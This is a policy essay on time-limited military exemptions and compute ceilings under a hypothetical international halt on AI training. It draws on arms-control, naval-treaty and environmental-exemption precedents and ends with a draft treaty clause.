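The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed by President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A member of the Soviet delegation recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that the negotiators left the number to their leaders. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons.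 Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised that to 150 at the defence secretary's insistence. Van der Vink and Paine think the higher figure appealed mainly because it would hardly disturb the American weapons programme. A ministry planning a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations would have the same reason to propose a compute ceiling just above that.

The limit did not take effect until 1976. In the meantime the United States tested designs with two to seven times the permitted yield, and collected the data it needed for the warheads of its next missiles. The treaty also set no limit on the number of tests. Over the next 14 years the United States carried out about 220 nuclear explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. (A companion treaty applied the same limit to explosions for digging canals and similar work, so that neither side could pass off a large weapons test as civilian.)

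The two governments then quarrelled over measurement. Each estimated the other's yields from seismic waves, with a formula of this kind:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + site correction

The United States had worked out A and B largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits waves better, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American one of the same size. In 1977 an American review panel accepted that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

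The estimates were also subject to random error. American officials described them as accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reported sceptics' view that this made the treaty basically unverifiable. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a cheat could not rely on the error to hide a violation, because a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and about the same chance of being measured at 600 or more. They conclude that the Soviet results were consistent with the limit and that American officials exaggerated the doubts to delay a complete test ban. Paine was not a neutral observer, since his employer, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had helped to install seismic stations around the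 Soviet test site.

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields on site with CORRTEX, a cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The United States and the Soviet Union tested the method together in 1988. CORRTEX reportedly measured an American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while Soviet seismic instruments measured it at 140.

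The 1990 protocol settled the dispute by allowing both methods. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, each side could use cables at the other's test site and seismometers on the other's territory. The two sides also exchanged data on past explosions, which helped correct for the difference in geology. The original treaty had provided for such an exchange only after ratification, and the Senate was withholding ratification partly because it doubted the measurements. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with making ratification possible in December 1990.

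Inspectors estimating the size of a training run from outside would face similar uncertainty. In 12 days, 1,000 chips perform about 6 × 10²³ operations at 30 per cent utilisation and about 10²⁴ at 50 per cent. The parties could narrow the range by watching a run of known size at each site before the ceiling took effect. Staying under the ceiling would be easier than staying under the test ban's yield limit, because engineers can stop a training run at any time. Nobody can predict a yield exactly, so the test ban tolerated one or two slight accidental breaches a year.

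### Tonnage limits on navies

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both the size of each capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) and the total tonnage of capital ships in each fleet. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

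The treaty effectively stopped new battleships for a decade, according to *Warships After Washington* (Pen and Sword Books), but it also led navies to seek more fighting power from each permitted ton. The British put all the main guns of HMS Nelson forward of the bridge, so that heavy armour had to cover less of the ship. Navies also rebuilt old battleships with better engines and protection, much as a defence ministry might keep improving an old AI model.

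The treaty limited smaller warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. All five navies soon built cruisers at or near that size. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) criticised the conference for creating a type of ship that every navy had to have, although European navies' experience of war gave no reason to build it. The Americans had tried and failed to extend the tonnage ratio to other classes, according to Weapons and Warfare, and the new cruisers were too expensive for Britain to build in the numbers it needed. The London treaty of 1930 set totals for British, American and Japanese cruisers.

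Neither treaty provided for inspectors, and some Italian and Japanese cruisers weighed well over what their governments declared. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The historian Stephen Pelz, cited by the U.S. Naval Institute, saw the failure of that year's talks as the start of the naval race that ended at Pearl Harbor.

A compute ceiling could have the same side effects. If it limited only training, ministries would spend on whatever remained unrestricted, such as running old models on far more chips. A state with no plans for a military training site might build one with 1,000 chips only because its rivals were entitled to one.

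### What counts towards the ceiling

Fine-tuning is awkward to count because many strong models already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. If the ceiling included their original training, a ministry could not legally repair any of them. If it treated every new run separately, ten runs of 10²³ operations would add 10²⁴ to an old model. A better rule would add up all training done on each old model and its descendants from the day the halt began. A limit of 10²³ operations on that total would still allow more than 300 security repairs of 3 × 10²⁰ operations each.

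Instead of training a model, a ministry could also buy one from a contractor or an ally. The Washington treaty's size limits on warships covered any ship "acquired by, or constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a party, and the treaty forbade parties to transfer warships to foreign navies. Similar wording would count all the compute used to train a purchased model towards the buyer's ceiling, unless the model predates the halt.

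Distillation, in which engineers train one model on another's output, is harder. Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters writes 100 billion tokens, and the ministry trains a model with 50 billion parameters on them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token and training about six, so

writing: 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹¹ = 10²³ operations

training: 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹¹ = 3 × 10²² operations

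The MIRI draft's definition of a training run covers the second figure but not the first, because generating text changes no parameters. The naval treaties had a similar gap, since they excluded fuel from a ship's weight. A ceiling should count both figures. It should also bar a ministry from distilling a model that someone else trained above the ministry's own limit, because a small run could otherwise give the ministry much of the larger model's capability.

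A ceiling on training does not limit heavy use of a finished model, even when the extra computing time greatly improves the results. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a trend towards heavier use could weaken an agreement based on training compute. A limit on chips or a yearly ceiling on all computation does restrict such use. Under a yearly ceiling of 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the 500-billion-parameter model could process about 14 million tokens a day for each of 1,000 analysts. Analysts reading reports would struggle to use that many tokens, but AI agents doing research could.

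### Equal or proportional ceilings

The Washington ratio of five to five to three roughly followed the strength of the existing fleets. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower figure because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States and Britain also promised Japan that they would build no new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Many Japanese officers still resented the ratio.

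Ceilings set in proportion to each country's existing chips would be far more lopsided. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures that attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to China, less than 6 per cent. If effective compute normally grows 13.5-fold a year, as in the earlier progress estimates, a five-to-three ratio in the size of training runs amounts to only about ten weeks of progress, and a 25-to-one ratio to about 15 months. Preserving the American lead of around seven months that Finke assumes would require a ratio of about 4.6 to one, which would give China little reason to sign.

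Equal ceilings are easier to defend, but they would end the United States' lead in computing power, though not any lead it has in methods. A mixed arrangement might be easier to agree on. Both countries would have the same compute ceiling for each model, because that ceiling largely determines how capable the model can be, but the United States could have more chips for running its models. China might still object, because the extra chips would also support more AI research.

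### A possible allowance

A narrow allowance might give each state one declared site with 1,000 H100-equivalents. The site could use up to 3 × 10²⁴ operations a year for training, with no more than 10²⁴ for any one model, and the per-model limit would fall every year. These numbers are illustrative. Training would occupy the chips for about 35 days a year, and analysts could use them the rest of the time.

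The limit for each model would start at the MIRI draft's general limit, so the ministry could not train a larger model than a company could. Unlike a company, it would not need American and Chinese inspectors to approve its data and code. That would meet the objection about secrecy without giving the ministry a more powerful model. The ministry's planned run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations would remain illegal. If negotiators raised the ceiling to allow it, the ministry would be about seven months of normal progress ahead of anyone who kept to the general limit.

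The chip limit should include chips in storage, because the ministry could install them as soon as it decided to leave the agreement. For the same reason, Scher and colleagues would let their Executive Council cap yearly chip production. The 5,000 chips that run old models for the ministry's analysts would exceed the allowance, so they would have to stay at a separate site with links too slow for large training runs.

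The training site should not be on a military base. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that inspections at military installations are more likely to leak sensitive information, and that other computing that uses a lot of power in the same building would make electricity measurements ineffective. A ministry may dislike having its most advanced AI project off base, where it is easier to attack, but it could fence the site as long as inspectors could still enter.

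## Expiry dates and reporting duties for military exemptions

A ceiling limits the size of an exempt training programme, but the programme could still run for decades. A sunset clause ends an exemption on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. Its effect depends on who must renew the exemption, what evidence they need, and whether the ceiling falls at each renewal.

Suppose a halt allows a defence ministry to keep a training site for one year. If the ministry's own head of government can extend the permission with a signature, the expiry date only adds some paperwork for the ministry. If other states have to vote for renewal, the exemption ends if they do nothing, so the ministry has to persuade governments that gain nothing from its project. If the exemption instead continued until other states voted to stop it, the states that opposed it would have to win the vote.

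### Yearly applications for methyl bromide

Farmers inject methyl bromide, a toxic gas, into soil to kill pests before planting. It also destroys ozone, so the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required industrialised countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. Governments could still ask for exemptions for "critical uses", one year at a time.

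In the United States, growers who want to use methyl bromide apply to the government by 15 September, and the government asks the treaty's parties to approve the uses that qualify, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. A government must show that going without the gas would significantly disrupt a market, that no feasible alternative exists, that existing stocks are insufficient and that research on replacements is under way. A committee of specialists under the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) may recommend all, part or none of the requested amount, or declare itself unable to assess the request if information is missing. The parties then decide at their annual meeting.

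The table gives the amounts for industrialised countries, in tonnes, from TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

| Year of use | Requested | Approved | Approved for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 5,356 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 442 |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 0 |
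| 2020 | 34 | 34 | 0 |

The last approval was for 2.85 tonnes, for a strawberry nursery in Canada in 2025. *Decision XXXVI/8* of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol required Canada to report on its use by 1 February and recorded that Canada had already committed not to apply for 2026. TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) confirms that nobody else applied either.

This decline happened mainly because governments asked for less each year. Over the first ten years the parties approved 86 per cent of what industrialised countries requested, so refusals explain little of it. Growers were finding substitutes, and the need to justify every tonne again the following year presumably encouraged them to look.

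The system had faults that an AI agreement could easily repeat. American companies held about 13,000 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the American exemption for 2005. Only countries that apply for exemptions have to report their stocks, so a country that stops applying can stop reporting. TEAP suspects that about 1,000 tonnes remain unreported. Renewal also became routine once the amounts were small. The parties approved the same 5.261 tonnes for the Canadian nursery every year from 2015 to 2020.

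The same treaty also has an exemption with no expiry date or yearly approval, which lets governments use unlimited methyl bromide to treat goods such as timber and grain for quarantine or just before shipment. Reported use under this exemption was still about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, although TEAP (2025) had earlier put it nearer 10,000. Some quarantine pests are hard to kill in any other way, which explains part of the difference from farm use. But roughly a third of the gas is used for pre-shipment treatment, for which TEAP considers several alternatives at least as effective. Yearly review therefore seems to have made a real difference to farm use, even allowing for the easier substitution there.

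### Groom Lake

The American exemption for the Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, better known as Area 51, also lasted one year at a time. In 1994 former workers and two widows sued, alleging that the Air Force had burned toxic waste there in open pits. The court held that the federal waste law made no exception for classified information but allowed the president to grant one, which President Clinton did in September 1995.

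The exemption, printed in the Federal Register (1995), covered only waste rules that would require disclosing classified information about the site to unauthorised people. To renew it, the president had to determine again that it was in the "paramount interest" of the United States. The president needed no approval from outside the White House and reported to Congress afterwards. *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the United States Air Force Operating Location* (Clinton, 1998) notified Congress on 31 January 1998 of an exemption granted on 26 September 1997.

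Clinton and George W. Bush issued nine of these determinations, one each year from 1995 to 2003. The wording in the Federal Register (2003) is almost the same as in 1995. The published record does not support the claim, sometimes made, that presidents still renew the exemption every year. The journalist Matthew Phelan found no renewal after 2003 when he was seeking documents about the site in 2022.

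The exemption's expiry did not lead to the release of the records either. Phelan, in *1994-1997 EPA Reports on Area 51 / Groom Lake / Nellis*, argued that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could now release its inspection reports because the exemption had expired, but the agency replied that it had no such records.

The exemption never grew. It protected secrets, which do not shrink from year to year, so renewals had nothing to reduce. Its history mainly shows that a president who alone judges whether an exemption is needed will probably keep deciding that it is. Presidents still grant such exemptions. In April 2026 President Trump exempted Air Force jet training in three western states from most water-pollution rules for a year, while a lawsuit over that training was under way, according to the White House's *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training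 Operations* (2026).

### Two years off from the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act has a stricter test. The president may exempt a plant from limits on toxic air pollution for up to two years if the technology to comply is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. The president can renew the exemption for up to two years at a time. According to EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information*, companies could request an exemption by email until 31 March 2025.

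No president had used this power since Congress created it in 1970. *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026) reports that the White House approved more than 180 requests. By October 2026, 202 plants in 39 states and Puerto Rico had exemptions, according to *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026). The plants include chemical works, copper smelters and coal-fired power stations.

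The requirement that technology be unavailable has not restrained the president much. In autumn 2025 the EPA concluded that coke ovens, which make fuel for steelmaking, would have no significant immediate difficulty meeting new standards. Six weeks later the president determined that the technology to meet them was unavailable. This account comes from Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions*, written by a lawyer suing over the exemptions, but it rests on two public documents. The U.S. government's *Government Response Plaintiff Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that courts may not review the president's decision on chemical plants at all.

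Despite the two-year limit, an exemption can also end more than four years after it is signed. The president signed the first exemption for coal plants in April 2025, but its two years start on 8 July 2027, when the new rule would have taken effect (EPA, *Presidential Proclamation*). The EPA is meanwhile reconsidering the rules, so some of the plants may never have to comply. A government under a halt could similarly use a temporary exemption to continue its training programme while it worked to weaken the halt.

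Courts can interrupt this kind of repeated renewal, but slowly. From May 2025 the Energy Department used emergency orders, each lasting up to 90 days, to keep a Michigan coal plant open after its planned closure. A federal appeals court unanimously ruled in September 2026 that the department had exceeded its authority (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*).

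| Exemption | Who extends it | Evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | All parties, after expert review | No alternative, no stocks, research under way | Fell from 16,050 tonnes to none |
| Methyl bromide, quarantine and pre-shipment | Nobody; it does not expire | Use fits the definition | About 8,000 tonnes in 2024 |
| Groom Lake | President | Paramount interest | Nine published determinations, almost unchanged |
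| Clean Air Act | President | No technology; national security | 202 plants in about 18 months |

Who made the decision explains these outcomes better than the length of the term, which was one year for both the critical-use exemption and the Groom Lake exemption. Evidence had some influence when outsiders examined it, but the Clean Air Act's demanding test was of little use when the president alone judged whether it was met. The outcomes also depended on whether users had a substitute. Strawberry growers could grow healthy plants without methyl bromide, but a ministry that wants a stronger model may have no substitute for training one.

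### What climate reports leave out

Other parties cannot judge a renewal request without knowing what the programme has done, and climate agreements show how easily military activity can be left out of reported figures. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries reported their greenhouse gas emissions and accepted limits on them. At the urging of the United States, which never ratified the protocol, the parties excluded fuel used in multilateral operations under the UN Charter from national totals. Fuel for international flights and voyages, including military ones, also remained outside the totals. Fuel burned by armed forces at home still counted, so the military exemption was only partial, although it is often described as complete.

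The 2015 Paris Agreement has no military exemption, but its reporting rules let a government combine military figures with others to protect confidential information. A national report may therefore include the army's fuel in a total without showing how much the army used.

Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, two British organisations, estimated in 2022 that armed forces and their suppliers cause about 5.5 per cent of the world's emissions. They had to extrapolate from a few countries that publish usable data, and their range was 3.3 to 7 per cent. National totals already include much of this, since an arms factory's emissions are counted under industry. But outsiders have no separate military figure, so they cannot tell whether armed forces are cutting emissions or leaving the cuts to everyone else.

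A halt could fail in the same way if states declared only a national total of chips or training operations, because a ministry could expand its share as companies reduced theirs without changing the total. States therefore need to report the exempt programme's figures separately.

### A report on an exempt AI programme

A useful report would cover chips, training runs, purposes, evaluations, incidents and staff who move to other employers. Sending all of it to every party would reveal too much, and sending it only to a national legislature would reassure few people abroad, so different recipients could get different parts.

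| Subject | All parties | Inspectorate | National legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number and site | Serial numbers, repairs and chips in storage | Cost and suppliers |
| Runs | Yearly total and largest run | Advance notice, operations per model and meter records | Full technical plans |
| Purposes | Broad category, such as network defence | Why the ordinary approval procedure would not do | Intended operations |
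| Evaluations | Whether a model crossed an agreed danger threshold | Scores and methods, read on site | Full results, including weaknesses |
| Incidents | Theft of a model or loss of control, within 72 hours | Details needed to contain it | All incidents, including near misses |
| Staff transfers | Number who left for civilian developers | New employers and dates, without names | Names and any approvals |

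The parties would receive enough information to see whether the programme was growing. They would not receive detailed test results, because a list of a model's weaknesses would help anyone planning to attack or deceive it. Staff names should also be kept within the country, because a foreign intelligence service could use them. Serious incidents are the main exception to secrecy, because a stolen or uncontrolled model endangers other countries too.

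The value of reporting to a legislature depends on how independent it is, and China has no independent counterpart to the US Congress. The inspectorate should therefore receive any information that foreign governments need to rely on, and reports to legislatures should supplement this.

The timing of reports matters as much as their content. Under the illustrative allowance of 1,000 chips, a year's training takes only about 35 days, so all of it could start and finish between two quarterly reports. The ministry should therefore give 30 days' notice of each run and report the final number of operations within a week of finishing.

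A late report should bring an automatic penalty. The ministry would have to stop training the day after the deadline, and inspectors would seal the chips if the report was still missing after two weeks. Nobody would have to vote, so an ally could not block the penalty. The ministry could resume training once it had filed a complete report.

False reports are harder to penalize, because some are honest mistakes and a harsh penalty would encourage people to hide them. A ministry that corrected an error within 30 days, before inspectors found it, could keep its permission, but any excess operations would be deducted from its allowance for the next year. If inspectors found that a report was deliberately false, the ministry would lose its permission for three years. It could appeal, but the chips would stay sealed during the appeal.

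### A model clause

The following clause combines the expiry date, the reports and the ceilings. It is a draft for discussion and would need considerable legal work.

1. A party may train AI models for defence or intelligence at one declared site, within the limits in the annex on chips, yearly operations and operations per model.
2. The permission ends after one year. Every run must finish by then, and unused operations do not carry over.
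3. A party that wants another year must apply six months before the permission ends. It must identify a need that existing models cannot meet, explain why the ordinary approval procedure will not do, and describe its efforts to manage without new training.
4. An expert panel publishes a recommendation. Renewal requires the votes of two-thirds of the other parties. If they reach no decision, the permission ends.
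5. The limit on operations per model falls to a third each year. A renewal may reduce it further but may not raise it. After five years, only an amendment to the agreement can extend the permission.
6. The party must file the reports in the annex. A late report suspends training, and a deliberately false one ends the permission for three years.
7. When the permission ends, inspectors seal the training chips. The party may keep using models that it trained lawfully, but may not transfer them, and must report on them for as long as it keeps them.
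8. Neither war nor another party's suspected breach raises any limit.

When an exemption expires, no new models can be trained under it, but a model trained in its last week works just as well afterwards. Paragraph 7 deals with this problem, which barely arises with methyl bromide because a fumigant is gone once a farmer has used it.

The United States and China would probably reject the vote in paragraph 4. If they insisted on deciding alone, they could trade approvals. The yearly cut and the five-year end would then be the most important parts of the clause, because they take effect without a vote.

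### The clause in a war

Suppose a party is attacked and its ministry asks for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The clause forbids this. The ministry may think the refusal absurd, and a government that fears defeat may well break the seals or leave the agreement. But if it had only the 1,000 chips at its declared site, the training run would take about 58 days, giving the other parties some time to respond.

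An emergency exception would help a state under attack, but the attacker would claim it too. The parties could instead agree in advance that a state at war may quickly get more chips for running existing models, connected by links too slow for large training runs. The extra chips would help its analysts within days, while training a new model would take weeks or months. If fighting forced the inspectors to leave, they would seal the training chips first.

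### The clause and a suspected cheater

An expiry date is useful when the other parties suspect that a state has a hidden training site but cannot prove it. They would need evidence to punish the state, whereas they can end its exemption just by declining to renew it. Rivals could abuse this by inventing suspicions to close a lawful programme, though they would have to persuade more than a third of the voting parties.

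If the suspicion is correct, however, losing the declared site will do the cheater little harm. The honest rival is worse off, because its own limit keeps falling while the hidden programme may be growing. The clause gives the rival no larger reserve, so it must rely on challenge inspections, its own intelligence services and, as a last resort, the right to withdraw. A government that considers these inadequate has a serious reason to refuse the clause, and better inspection would address that concern more effectively than a longer exemption.

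### The clause and renewal by habit

A government might submit the same application every year, changing only the date. The panel can reject it as incomplete, but the Canadian nursery's six identical approvals suggest that even a conscientious panel may eventually stop objecting. The safeguard is the falling limit, which by the fifth year is down to about 1.2 × 10²² operations per model. That is close to the MIRI draft's reporting threshold, so a renewal granted out of habit would permit very little.

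The government would presumably notice this before the fifth year and ask to amend the annex. The United States and China could at first amend the MIRI draft by themselves, so requiring other parties to also approve any increase would make the falling limit much harder to undo.
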